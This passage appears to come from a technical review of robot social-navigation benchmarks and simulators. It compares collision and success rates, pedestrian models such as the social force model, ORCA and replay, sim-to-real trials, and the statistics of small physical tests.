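In Habitat 3.0 (2023), Puig and colleagues measured a human collision rate of 52% for a hand-written controller and 51% for their learned policy. The hand-written controller took the shortest path to the person and backed away whenever the person came within 1.5 metres. The task makes collisions likely because the robot has to stay one to two metres from a person who walks between random points, turns on the spot at every corner, and may then walk straight into the robot.

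Social-HM3D (2024) is closer to everyday navigation, since the robot only has to cross a scanned building to reach its goal. The number of people depends on the floor area, from at most two in spaces below 40 square metres to six in those above 80. The 2025 RoboSense Challenge used the same benchmark with about 500 new episodes. The table combines results from Gong and colleagues with the competition scores that Xiao and colleagues list. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

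| Robot | Reached the goal | Touched a person | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* (fixed route) | 46.1% | 53.5% | 0.4% |
| ORCA | 38.9% | 47.5% | 13.6% |
| Cancelli and colleagues' system | 20.1% | 34.0% | 45.9% |
| Falcon, 2024 | 55.2% | 43.0% | 1.9% |
| Falcon, 2025 competition | 54.0% | 39.2% | 6.8% |
| Competition winner, 2025 | 66.0% | 32.4% | 1.6% |

Cancelli and colleagues' robot touched people less often than Falcon did, but in almost half of its episodes it neither reached its goal nor touched anyone. A robot that gets stuck early meets fewer people, so the lower collision rate is weak evidence that this robot avoids people well. The competition winner rarely got stuck. If a collision rules out success, which seems likely from the scores, nearly all of the winner's failures were collisions with people.

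The competition shows some progress, since the winner touched someone in 34 fewer episodes than Falcon. But the eight-episode gap between first and fifth place could easily be chance.

By contrast, Van Der Meer and colleagues tested a robot with an all-round laser scanner among people who could see it, and it touched them in only 0.2% of episodes. The sensors, rooms and pedestrian model all differ from those of Social-HM3D, so we can't tell from the two rates which robot is safer.

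The 2026 benchmark SONG-Bench produced much lower success rates. *SONG* renders scanned rooms and people realistically enough to test robots that steer by camera. The robot drives at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the simulated people walk along fixed paths at 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. The researchers tested four published systems without further training. For comparison, five people steered the robot by keyboard, seeing only its camera view and the relative position of the goal.

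| Who steered | Success, easy | Stopped by obstacles, easy | Touched a person, easy | Success, hard | Touched a person, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 73.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 3.0% | 29.0% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Human operators | 95.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% | 18.5% |

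NoMaD touched nobody in the hard episodes, but 96% of those episodes ended because it touched walls or furniture. Obstacles also stopped it often in the easy episodes, so it had fewer chances to reach a person. Among the easy episodes that obstacles did not end, NoMaD touched a person in 11%, and SocialNav did so in 74%.

The researchers attribute NoMaD's lead to its training data, more than 100 hours of recordings from real places. The evidence for this is thin, because NoMaD succeeded in 43 of the 200 easy episodes and SocialNav in 38, and NoMaD received a picture of the goal instead of the goal's coordinates. Without people in the scenes, the four systems succeeded only 23% to 41% of the time, so recognising where they can drive accounts for much of their difficulty.

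The human operators touched someone in 18.5% of the hard episodes. Some of these collisions may be difficult for anyone to avoid, because the robot is slow, the view is limited and the people never give way.

### Successful runs that touch walls and furniture

SONG-Bench allows up to four contacts with static obstacles in a successful episode. Many other benchmarks do not count such contacts. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured how often these contacts occur. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, has no moving people and tests robots that follow written directions, such as going downstairs and stopping at the kitchen table, through scanned buildings.

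The simulator, Habitat, stores the floor area where the robot fits. When a forward command would take the robot outside this area, Habitat shortens the movement, and Pham and colleagues count this as a contact. In the usual setting, the robot then slides along the wall, so a collision hardly delays it. In the stricter setting, it stays where it is. The table gives results for six published systems on the same 1,839 routes, and its fourth column combines the second and third.

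| System | Success with sliding | Successful runs with contact | Success without any contact | Success when sliding is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

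OmniNav had the highest success rate but ranked fourth when only runs without contact counted. Turning off sliding cut its success rate by more than half. On a second set of longer routes, 78% to 79% of the successful runs by ETPNav and ETP-R1 included contact. The first contact typically came a third to almost halfway through the run, so contact did not happen only as the robot was stopping at the goal.

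Some programs infer a collision from the robot's failure to move. With sliding on, this method missed 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact, because a sliding robot keeps moving. For ETP-R1, it would have detected contact in 6.4% of successful runs instead of 41.7%.

Pham and colleagues also built a guard that checks each forward step against the depth image and records where the robot has been stuck. With sliding on, it removed 58% to 88% of the steps with contact in the four systems they tested, while success rates stayed about the same. VLN-SAFE doesn't record the force or speed of a contact, so these numbers don't measure damage.

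A benchmark can also make rare collisions count heavily by ending the episode at the first touch. *RVN-Bench*, by Lee, Heo and colleagues, does this while giving a camera-guided robot 32 goals in a row, each four to eight metres from the last. A robot with a 1% chance of hitting something on the way to each goal would complete all 32 in 72% of episodes. At 5%, it would do so in 19%. RVN-Bench has no moving people either, so it tests collision avoidance, which robots need around people, but not how they deal with people.

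### How simulated people decide where to walk

The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, calculates how each person speeds up, slows down or turns. A common version is

acceleration = (v₀e − v) / τ + Σ A × exp((R − d) / B) × n

The first term pulls the person back towards a preferred velocity. In it, v is the current velocity, v₀ the preferred speed, e the direction of the goal and τ the time this adjustment takes, often about half a second. The sum adds a push from every neighbour, where d is the distance between the person's centre and the neighbour's, R is the sum of their radii, and n points away from the neighbour. A sets the strength of the push and B how quickly it fades with distance. Walls push in a similar way.

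If A is 2 metres per second squared and B is 0.3 metres, a robot one metre away, measured between surfaces, pushes a person with an acceleration of 0.07 metres per second squared. At half a metre the acceleration is 0.38, and at 20 centimetres it is 1.03. With these settings, people barely react until the robot is very close. If the robot approaches exactly head-on, the push points straight back, so they slow down without stepping aside. Van Der Meer and colleagues use a variant that also accounts for the direction each person faces.

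ORCA works with velocities instead of forces. For each pair of agents, the program finds the relative velocities that would lead to contact within a set time, such as five seconds. If the current relative velocity is one of these, the program calculates the smallest change, u, that would just prevent the contact. Each side must then make at least half of it:

(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

Here v_A is the agent's current velocity, v is a possible new one and n is the direction of u. Every neighbour adds a condition like this. Among the velocities that satisfy every condition, the agent chooses the one closest to its preferred velocity.

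Suppose a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second and a person walking at 1.2 metres per second head straight for each other from five metres apart, and their combined radius is 0.55 metres. To avoid a collision, their relative velocity must change by about 0.24 metres per second, mostly sideways, so each contributes 0.12. If the person contributes nothing, the two are still on course to overlap by about 27 centimetres after the robot makes its half of the change. The program recalculates at every step, so the robot keeps making half of whatever correction remains and may still get past, but it may not have time if the person appears at close range.

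This weakness may be one reason ORCA did badly when it steered the robot in Social-HM3D, even though the program gave it everyone's exact position and velocity. Gong and colleagues also point out that ORCA assumes free space and can steer a robot into furniture while avoiding a person.

In replay, the simulator reads each person's next position from a recording. A learned predictor instead calculates movement in short stretches. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* uses one such predictor, a neural network called Trajectron++, for comparison. The researchers trained it on 82,880 pedestrian tracks from their own videos because the published version worked poorly on this data. The network uses up to 2.8 seconds of past movement by the people and the robot to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The simulator moves the people accordingly and repeats the process.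 Small errors can build up over an episode, and rare behaviour tends to disappear because the network learns mainly from common behaviour.

Real people can also control the simulated ones, as 30 volunteers did in a study by Puig and colleagues. This adds human judgement, but a volunteer using a keyboard can't feel a robot brush past them, and the method is far too slow to provide the millions of steps that training requires.

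### Whether the people can see the robot

In most pedestrian models, the robot can easily be made invisible, meaning that the simulated people don't react to it. The social force model does this if the robot is left out of the sum of forces on each person, and ORCA does it if the robot's constraint is left out. In replay, the robot is always invisible because the people follow recorded paths.

Simulated people avoid a visible robot, so if it misjudges a gap, the other person steps aside and the program records no collision. A robot can learn to exploit this, as one did in OpenSocInt by forcing people out of its way. An invisible robot has to do all the avoiding, so its mistakes show up as collisions. But it may learn that people never make room, and wait when real people would have let it through.

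Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A cautious robot predicts where each person might go and avoids all those places. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain the predictions are and the more floor they cover. In a dense crowd, they eventually cover every route, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

For example, suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot half a metre wide, with a gap of 1.4 metres between their bodies. If the robot allows for each person drifting inwards at 0.2 metres per second, the predicted gap shrinks by 0.4 metres for every second it looks ahead. After 2.25 seconds, the gap is only as wide as the robot. If the robot needs longer than that to reach the pair, it will predict that it can't pass between them, although real people would probably move apart.

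Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person's path do not solve the problem, because in a dense enough crowd, the paths of people who take no notice of the robot may leave no gap. People get through such crowds by adjusting to one another. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed that the robot predict its own movement and people's movements together, including the room people will make for it.

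The argument supports training with simulated people who react to the robot, but this training makes the robot's safety depend on how well their reactions match real ones. A robot trained with people who cooperate too much will drive at people who haven't noticed it. One compromise is to mix people who react with people who don't. In *Robots Ask the Way*, a quarter of the ORCA pedestrians ignore the robot.

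Few robots in recent benchmarks freeze. On SONG-Bench, robots ran out of time in at most 2% of episodes at any level of difficulty, even though the people never gave way. Most of these robots failed because they took too many risks or couldn't recognise obstacles. Trautman and Krause's argument about freezing concerns much denser crowds than those in most current benchmarks, so these results don't refute it.

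### A simulator made from walking videos

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* tests these choices most directly, because it changes the pedestrian model and keeps the scenes the same. The researchers split 44 public videos, filmed by people walking through 29 cities, into 25 for training and 19 for testing, with no city in both groups. They cut the videos into 20-second clips.

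For each clip, one neural network estimates the distance to every point in the image and the path of the camera. A second network rates how walkable each part of the ground is. The program uses both to draw a map with squares ten centimetres wide. At each moment the map contains only ground the camera has already filmed, so the robot can't use information from later in the clip. Other software finds the pedestrians and tracks their positions and speeds. The researchers discarded clips without people nearby, clips in which the person filming hardly moved, and clips with faulty reconstructions, which left 6,075 training episodes and 2,155 test episodes.

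The simulator produces the policy's inputs directly, without first generating images, which is what "policy state space" in the title means. These inputs are the map within ten metres of the robot, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people, the position of the goal and the policy's last command. Ten times a second, the policy outputs a speed and a turning rate. The simulator then moves the robot, shifts the map to match and takes the pedestrians' next positions from the recording. It runs about 1,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so 100 million steps of training take 26 hours.

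The robot may start up to two metres from where the camera was, and the goal can shift by the same amount, so the robot can't succeed by memorising the camera's path.

Only about a fifth of the map around the robot comes from measurements. The simulator treats ground the camera never filmed as free, so a robot could avoid recorded collisions by driving there. The robot covered 15.2% of its distance on such ground, compared with 11.2% for the people who filmed the videos. When the researchers penalised another version for driving on unfilmed ground, the share fell from 14.4% to 12.7%, and its success rate fell from 91.4% to 87.4%. The main version therefore seems to gain little from unfilmed ground, although hitting a wall there would not count as a collision.

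In the test videos, the robot reached its goal in 92.6% of episodes. It touched a pedestrian in 3.7% and a static obstacle in 1.9%, and ran out of time in 1.8%. The failures were concentrated in a few busy places, and 27 of the 159 happened on one shopping street in Zurich with trams and cyclists.

More training video reduced collisions with people but had no consistent effect on collisions with obstacles. The robot touched a pedestrian in 13.5% of episodes when trained on a quarter of the videos, 5.0% when trained on half, and 4.4% when trained on all of them. Most of the benefit came from the first half, so adding more videos of the same kind may not eliminate the remaining collisions.

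These crowds were mostly thin, with an average of 2.3 pedestrians per frame and none in about a third of the frames. The recorded pedestrians had also left room for the person filming, whose route the robot roughly follows. Replay therefore includes some of the cooperation that Trautman and Krause describe, even though nobody reacts to the robot.

### Swapping the pedestrians

The researchers then trained the same policy with two kinds of pedestrians that react. In the social force version, pedestrians are drawn along their recorded paths but move away from the robot and from each other. In the other, Trajectron++ moves them. Each robot trained for 30 million steps and took the same 2,155 tests with all three kinds of pedestrians. The table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the robot touched a pedestrian.

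| Trained with | Tested with replay | Tested with social force | Tested with Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 91.4% (4.4%) | 93.4% (1.8%) | 91.9% (4.1%) |
| Social force | 75.6% (21.1%) | 88.7% (7.6%) | 75.5% (21.8%) |
| Trajectron++ | 90.0% (5.7%) | 93.3% (2.3%) | 91.3% (5.2%) |

All three robots touched people less than half as often when the people moved according to the social force model as when they moved along their recorded paths. The robots and episodes were the same, so the people must have prevented the other collisions by making way. A benchmark that uses social force pedestrians would therefore miss more than half of these robots' collisions.

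The Trajectron++ pedestrians hid almost none. The network receives the robot's movements as input, but the simulated pedestrians apparently reacted to them very little. A pedestrian model that can react in principle therefore won't necessarily react realistically.

The robot trained with social force pedestrians came last in every test, including the one with social force pedestrians. It probably learned too little about avoiding people because the pedestrians did much of the avoiding during training. The researchers did not test this explanation.

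All of these tests used scenes from the same kind of video. To test outside those scenes, the researchers chose Arena, a family of simulators for social navigation. In *Demonstrating Arena 5.0*, Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues (2025) describe its fifth version, which can generate hospitals, offices and other buildings, and people who run towards the robot or block its way. They demonstrate it with sample plots that average 15 runs of each planner in every test world. Two of them, Volodymyr Shcherbyna and Harold Soh, also worked on the video simulator, so Arena is a separate test but not an entirely independent one.

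In Arena, a wheeled robot had to travel 18 to 22 metres along a street among up to 14 pedestrians, who followed a social force model and could see the robot. Any contact ended the episode. In the 160 scenarios, people approached the robot, crossed its path or walked the same way. The researchers trained new versions of their three robots for 200 million steps and compared them with three published systems, HEIGHT, AttnGraph and CrowdSurfer. Every robot received the pedestrians' exact positions.

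| Robot | Success | Touched a person | Touched a wall | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with replay | 81.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Trained with Trajectron++ | 70.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trained with social force | 58.1% | 39.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| HEIGHT | 75.0% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| CrowdSurfer | 42.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AttnGraph | 35.0% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 19.4% |

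The robot that trained with social force pedestrians touched someone in almost two-fifths of episodes, even though Arena uses the same kind of model. The two versions of the model probably differ in how early and how strongly people react. A robot that has learned to rely on people stepping aside at one metre will run into people who do so at half a metre. The researchers did not test this explanation either.

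Training with replay did not make the robot noticeably timid, which had been a worry because the simulated pedestrians cannot see the robot. The robot ran out of time in 3.8% of episodes, and its average speed of 0.49 metres per second matched that of the robot trained with social force. In the most crowded scenarios, with 10 to 14 pedestrians, it succeeded 74.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for HEIGHT. Even these scenarios, however, are far less crowded than a packed station.

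The robot trained with replay succeeded in 130 scenarios and HEIGHT in 120, a gap that could be chance. HEIGHT had also never trained on scenes like these, although it had a laser scanner and a planned route to follow, which the video-trained robots lacked. The 37-scenario gap between the robots trained with replay and with social force is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. But the researchers report only one robot of each kind in Arena, and another training run could have produced a different result.

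### What carries over from one simulator to another

Collision rates vary a lot between simulators. The robot trained with replay touched a pedestrian in 3.7% of the test videos, while the version trained for longer did so in 13.8% of the Arena scenarios. The Arena routes were at most about 50% longer, which can't explain a rate almost four times as high. Cancelli and colleagues measured human collision rates of 20.5% and 21.7% for their best robots, but Gong and colleagues measured 34.0% for their method on Social-HM3D.

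Rankings seem to be more stable. In all three video tests and in Arena, robots trained with replay came first, those trained with Trajectron++ second and those trained with social force last. The gaps were much less predictable, with the top two 0.1 points apart in one test and 11 points apart in Arena.

Puig and colleagues tested whether a simulated ranking of two robots would hold when real people controlled the partner each robot helped to tidy a house. With unfamiliar simulated partners, one robot completed the task in about 51% of episodes and the other in about 72%. With 30 volunteers, both completed it every time, so the largest difference between the robots disappeared. The robot that saved its simulated partners more time also saved the volunteers more, but the difference in the number of steps they needed was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that simulated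 rankings hold with people, and it concerns efficiency, not collisions.

A simple breakdown shows why a benchmark can't provide a contact rate for real corridors:

contacts per kilometre = conflicts per kilometre × share the robot fails to resolve × share of those the person also fails to resolve

Benchmark designers largely control how many conflicts occur. In SONG-Bench, for instance, they choose many of the starting points and goals so that the robot's route passes close to a pedestrian. The pedestrian model determines how many of the robot's mistakes the simulated people correct. In the video simulator, the same robot, trained with replayed pedestrians, made contact in 4.4% of episodes when tested with replayed pedestrians and in 1.8% when tested with social-force pedestrians.

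Only the middle factor describes the robot, and even that depends on the sensors and on how predictably people move. Two robots tested under the same rules face the same conflicts and the same pedestrian model, so it is reasonable to compare their scores. To estimate the number of contacts with real people from either score, we would need to measure how often conflicts arise in a particular building and how often the people there step aside in time.

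## Trials of simulation-trained robots near real people

In a physical trial, the robot must detect people with its own sensors, and real people decide how to react to it. Recent trials are small, and some papers describe them without reporting how many runs failed.

### Twenty runs with a four-legged robot

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* reports one of the more detailed trials. The researchers ran the policy trained among replayed pedestrians, without further training, on a Unitree Go2, a dog-shaped robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal eight to ten metres away while people walked through five scripted encounters. Each encounter took place twice indoors and twice outdoors, for 20 runs per policy.

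A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian. The paper does not specify how the researchers measured this distance. It can't be the distance between centres, because the centres of the simulated robot and person are at least half a metre apart when the two touch. If it is the gap between surfaces, a pass at 31 centimetres counted as a success. In the passing experiment by Neggers and colleagues, volunteers rated a slightly wider gap of 36 centimetres six out of seven for comfort.

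The robot trained with replay succeeded in 19 runs (nine indoors and ten outdoors), the version trained with Trajectron++ pedestrians in 15, and a standard planner in eight. The planner, MPPI from the open-source navigation software Nav2, tries out many short movements in a model and favours those that score best. It treated each person as an obstacle at their current position and ignored their speed, so it often held its course until somebody was close. The learned policies received estimates of people's velocities and could slow down or move aside earlier. A planner with the same estimates might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show that learned policies are safer than planners in general.

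All three also ran with the same collision monitor, a separate safety program that can slow or stop a robot when something gets too close. The paper does not report how often the monitor intervened, so we can't tell how many of the 19 successes the policy would have achieved without it.

The one failure happened indoors, and the researchers attribute it to a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, which left the robot too little time to avoid an approaching person. The policy had averaged 1.28 metres per second in the simulated test videos. At that speed, the robot moves 60 centimetres in about half a second, while a person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers roughly the same distance. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.2 seconds to move that far, and the person covers 1.6 metres. Driving slowly reduces the force of a collision, but it requires the robot to start avoiding people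 sooner, and this robot had little training at low speeds.

The paper does not say who the walkers were, how fast they walked or whether they had instructions about giving way to the robot.

### Other tests on physical robots

*SONG* used the same model of robot with a depth camera. The robot had to reach a goal seven metres straight ahead while one person, or two people in single file, walked towards it. The researchers tested the published policy NavDP before and after fine-tuning, which meant training the finished network further on about 2,000 drives in SONG's simulator. People steered some of these drives, and a planner that had everyone's exact position steered the others.

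Before fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 runs with one person and 1 of 20 with two. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in 4 of 20 with one person and 2 of 20 with two. The researchers conclude that their simulated data helps in the real world, but the evidence is weak. Overall, successes rose from 3 in 40 runs to 6 in 40, and if fine-tuning had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time. The success rates also don't distinguish collisions with people from other failures.

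In *NavIsaacLab*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested a small wheeled robot, Scout Mini, in a busy school corridor and a crowded lobby. They had trained its policy entirely in simulation, where the simulated people had jointed bodies. In the corridor, the robot turned slightly to make room for someone coming the other way. In the lobby, it found a gap when two approaching people and an obstacle hemmed it in. The paper does not report the number of attempts, the robot's speed or what would have counted as failure.

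Two successful runs can't support the researchers' conclusion that their simulator is realistic enough for policies to transfer directly to real robots. Even if they made no other attempts, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. If they chose these runs from a larger number, the successes don't set any upper limit on the failure rate.

Vaglio and colleagues tested their leg-sensing policy on a TurtleBot 4, a low wheeled robot, indoors with five or six participants walking around. They report that the robot travelled successfully between waypoints in several experiments and stopped only when a person blocked every way past, but they give no counts.

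Malmir and colleagues tested TASC on a commercial service robot, which drove across a real floor at half its normal speed while a program supplied the positions of five simulated pedestrians. The robot had no software for detecting real people, so it could not react to those in the room. They say the test was not a sim-to-real evaluation, because that would require the robot to perceive real people itself. The test does show that the policy can control the real motors at 60 commands per second.

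A test like this could also isolate one part of the transfer problem. If the physical robot hit more virtual people than its simulated copy did, the cause would have to be the motors, the robot's estimate of its own position or the control software. Malmir and colleagues don't report a collision rate for the physical robot, so this comparison is not possible.

### A robot that learned from real drives

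*Ratatouille* trained its policy to imitate 11 hours of real-world driving rather than training it in simulation. The researchers recorded the driving with a wheeled Clearpath Jackal on a university campus, prioritizing busy times between classes. A conventional controller kept the robot on a set path in 73% of the recorded data, and a human operator took over when necessary. The researchers tested the policy in 24 runs, each with four to six people who stood still, walked or did a mixture of both.

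Ratatouille succeeded in 19 of the 24 runs. Plain imitation learning from the same drives succeeded in nine, and SCAND, an older imitation method, in six. Ratatouille had about 0.01 collisions per metre, compared with 0.06 for plain imitation and 0.08 for SCAND. Because the 0.01 is rounded, Ratatouille's measured rate could be anywhere from five to fifteen collisions per kilometre.

The plain imitation and SCAND robots often drove straight into people. When the plain imitation robot did so, the researchers paused the run, let the person step away and then continued. The Ratatouille robot's collisions were mostly light clips while it was turning.

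The researchers also tested Ratatouille in a public food court at lunchtime. It went around people who were standing, moved with the crowd and slowed down in cluttered places, but it occasionally collided with someone. In one case a person jumped in front of it, and in another it clipped someone while trying to go around them. The researchers give no collision rate for the food court.

The robot that learned from real drives faced a lunch crowd, while the Go2 faced a few scripted walkers, so these collisions don't show that learning from real drives is less safe than learning in simulation. If the researchers had stopped after a handful of scripted encounters, they might have recorded no collisions.

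### How much twenty runs can show

Results from a small number of runs are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The table gives 95% ranges, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions that assumes the runs are independent.

| Policy | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, trained with replay | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Go2, trained with Trajectron++ | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
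| Go2, MPPI planner | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| NavDP with one walker, before fine-tuning | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |
| NavDP with one walker, after fine-tuning | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% |
| Ratatouille | 19 of 24 | 60% to 91% |
| Plain imitation | 9 of 24 | 21% to 57% |

The robot trained with replay was almost certainly better than MPPI in these encounters. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 19 to 8 would arise less than 0.1% of the time. Its advantage over the version trained with Trajectron++ could be chance, because a gap as large as 19 to 15 would arise about 18% of the time if those two were equally good. Researchers need about 50 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 95% and 75%, and about 430 if the rates are 95% and 90%.

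The runs are not fully independent either. Each policy's 20 runs repeat at most ten situations, and the same walkers may have taken part in many of them, so the true ranges are probably wider than those in the table.

Contact rates are harder still to establish, because contacts should be rare. Suppose a robot has n encounters without touching anyone. The highest contact rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, follows from

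(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a robot completes 20 encounters without a contact, the 95% upper confidence bound on its contact rate is 14%. A robot with a one-in-eight chance of hitting each person would have a 7% chance of completing 20 encounters without a contact. When the number of encounters, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Encounters without contact | Highest plausible contact rate |
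|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a robot touches fewer than one person in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 encounters without a contact. If they plan a test that allows one contact, they need about 4,700.

The driving time is manageable. The Go2's successful indoor runs averaged 31 seconds, so 3,000 would take about 26 hours, plus the time to reset the scene. Getting enough variety is harder. Repeating five scripts 600 times each would establish the contact rate for those scripts but provide little evidence about the rate on a crowded pavement.

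### Scripts and low speeds

A script gives each policy the same task, which makes comparisons fairer. Ratatouille notes that people would inevitably respond differently to the first robot they met than to the last.

But a script also removes surprises. The walker knows that a robot is coming, roughly where it will pass, and that somebody is watching. If the robot fails to react, the walker can stop or step aside, and the run may still count as a success. During the drives on campus, passers-by deliberately blocked the robot, walked beside it in groups, stood talking in clusters or looked at their phones. Five scripts can't cover much of this behaviour, and they leave out situations that would be dangerous to test, such as a toddler running towards the robot.

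Trials at low speed also provide limited evidence about safety at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows faster than speed. Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second. From 0.5 metres per second, it travels 15 centimetres before braking and 12.5 while braking, so it stops within 28 centimetres. From 1.3 metres per second, the maximum in the video simulator, it travels 39 centimetres before braking and 85 while braking, so it needs 1.24 metres. A policy that reacts late may avoid a collision at the lower speed but hit someone at the higher one. The impact would also be much harder, as the crash tests with dummies show.

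In successful outdoor runs, the Go2 using the policy trained with replay averaged 0.48 metres per second, about a third of a normal walking pace. A trial at 0.5 metres per second is good evidence only for robots that will stay at or below that speed in daily use.

### Running the same policies in both worlds

One way to measure transfer is to run several policies in a real room and in a simulated copy of it, then compare the scores. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, did this with a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They set up tall cardboard boxes in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory and scanned each arrangement to make a virtual replica. The robot drove the same 15 routes three times under each of nine policies, for 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took more than 40 hours.

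To summarise the agreement, Kadian and colleagues used the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

correlation = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

A value near 1 means policies with higher simulated scores also do better in reality, in close proportion. A value near 0 means the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

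With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 for path efficiency (SPL) and 0.18 for success rate. Almost every policy succeeded in nearly all its simulated runs, but real success rates varied widely.

Much of the problem came from Habitat's sliding rule, which the policies had learned to exploit by pressing against an obstacle and slipping around its corner. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if the line cut through the obstacle, so some paths came out shorter than the shortest possible route. On the real robot, a bump sensor stopped the motors on contact.

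Kadian and colleagues then tested 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.875 for path efficiency and 0.844 for success. Of the 36 pairs of policies, five ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality, down from nine.

Three of the policies show the effect clearly. With sliding on, their path efficiency in the virtual laboratory was almost the same, at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80, but in the real room they scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44, which is the same order as in the real room.

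The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to measure the result. The correlations are also very uncertain with only nine policies. The 95% confidence interval for the success correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 before the change and from 0.41 to 0.97 after it. Still, the improvement has a clear physical reason. A follow-up paper, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also turned sliding off.

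The laboratory had no people in it, and a run could include up to 40 collisions before it counted as a failure. That limit may be reasonable for collisions with cardboard boxes but not with people, so the correlations can't be applied to social navigation. However, the exploit has a counterpart in social navigation, where the OpenSocInt robot learned to force simulated people aside.

*Ratatouille* comes closer to a paired test with people. The researchers ran the full system and plain imitation both in a simulator with ORCA pedestrians and among real people, on similar paths.

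| Policy | Success in simulation | Success among real people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratatouille | 98.1% | 79% |
| Plain imitation | 27.8% | 38% |

The policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality, but its lead shrank from 70 percentage points to about 42. The simulator also greatly underestimated Ratatouille's failure rate, at about 2% of runs instead of 21%. Two policies are too few for a meaningful correlation, since two points always lie on a straight line and give a coefficient of 1 or −1.

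The Go2 trial offers similar evidence: the robot trained with replay beat the one trained with Trajectron++, as it had in simulation. The physical trial did not include the version trained with social force pedestrians, which had done far worse than the other two in simulation. Including it would have been a stronger test of whether the simulated ranking holds.

*Beyond Isolation* (2026) ran a single policy, Uni-NaVid, on a wheeled robot in a real scene and in a digital reconstruction of it. The paper describes the behaviour in the two as qualitatively consistent, but this description doesn't measure how accurately the simulation predicts real behaviour.

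Simulated collision rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three robots touch people in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated encounters and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, but the real rates are ten times as high. A developer could still use this simulator to choose between the robots, but a hospital deciding whether to admit one could not rely on its simulated collision rate.

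### Missed and late detections

On the Go2, the software started tracking a person only when a cluster of laser points matched a detection from the camera. This reduces false alarms, but if either method misses a person, the policy gets no information about them.

Late detection matters most at short range. If a person walking at 1.3 metres per second comes around a corner two metres from a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, they meet in 1.1 seconds. A detector that needs half a second to confirm the person leaves the robot 0.6 seconds to respond.

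Estimating people's velocities is harder than finding their positions. If each position has a typical error of ten centimetres and the software compares two positions a tenth of a second apart, the resulting velocity has a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, about a person's walking speed. Comparing positions a full second apart cuts the error to 0.14 metres per second, but the estimate then lags when someone stops or turns. TASC's simulator omits this difficulty by giving the policy everyone's exact velocity.

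In one simulated test, Malmir and colleagues made the policy's time-to-collision input faulty by fixing it at the value for "no threat", while still supplying everyone's position and velocity. With ten pedestrians in the room, the share of episodes in which the robot hit one rose from 17.4% to 56.5%. A real detector would fail in other ways, and a policy trained with such failures might cope better.

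### Delay and braking

After the software detects a person, the tracker, the policy and the motors add further delay before the robot responds. The Go2's policy issues a command ten times per second, so up to a tenth of a second can pass before it uses a new measurement. The TASC policy computes a command in less than ten milliseconds, but this is only part of the total delay.

None of these trials reports how quickly the robot responds to a person's movement or its stopping distance, so we can't tell how much either contributed to the failures. Both are simple to measure, for example by moving a dummy into the robot's path and filming the dummy and the robot with a high-speed camera.

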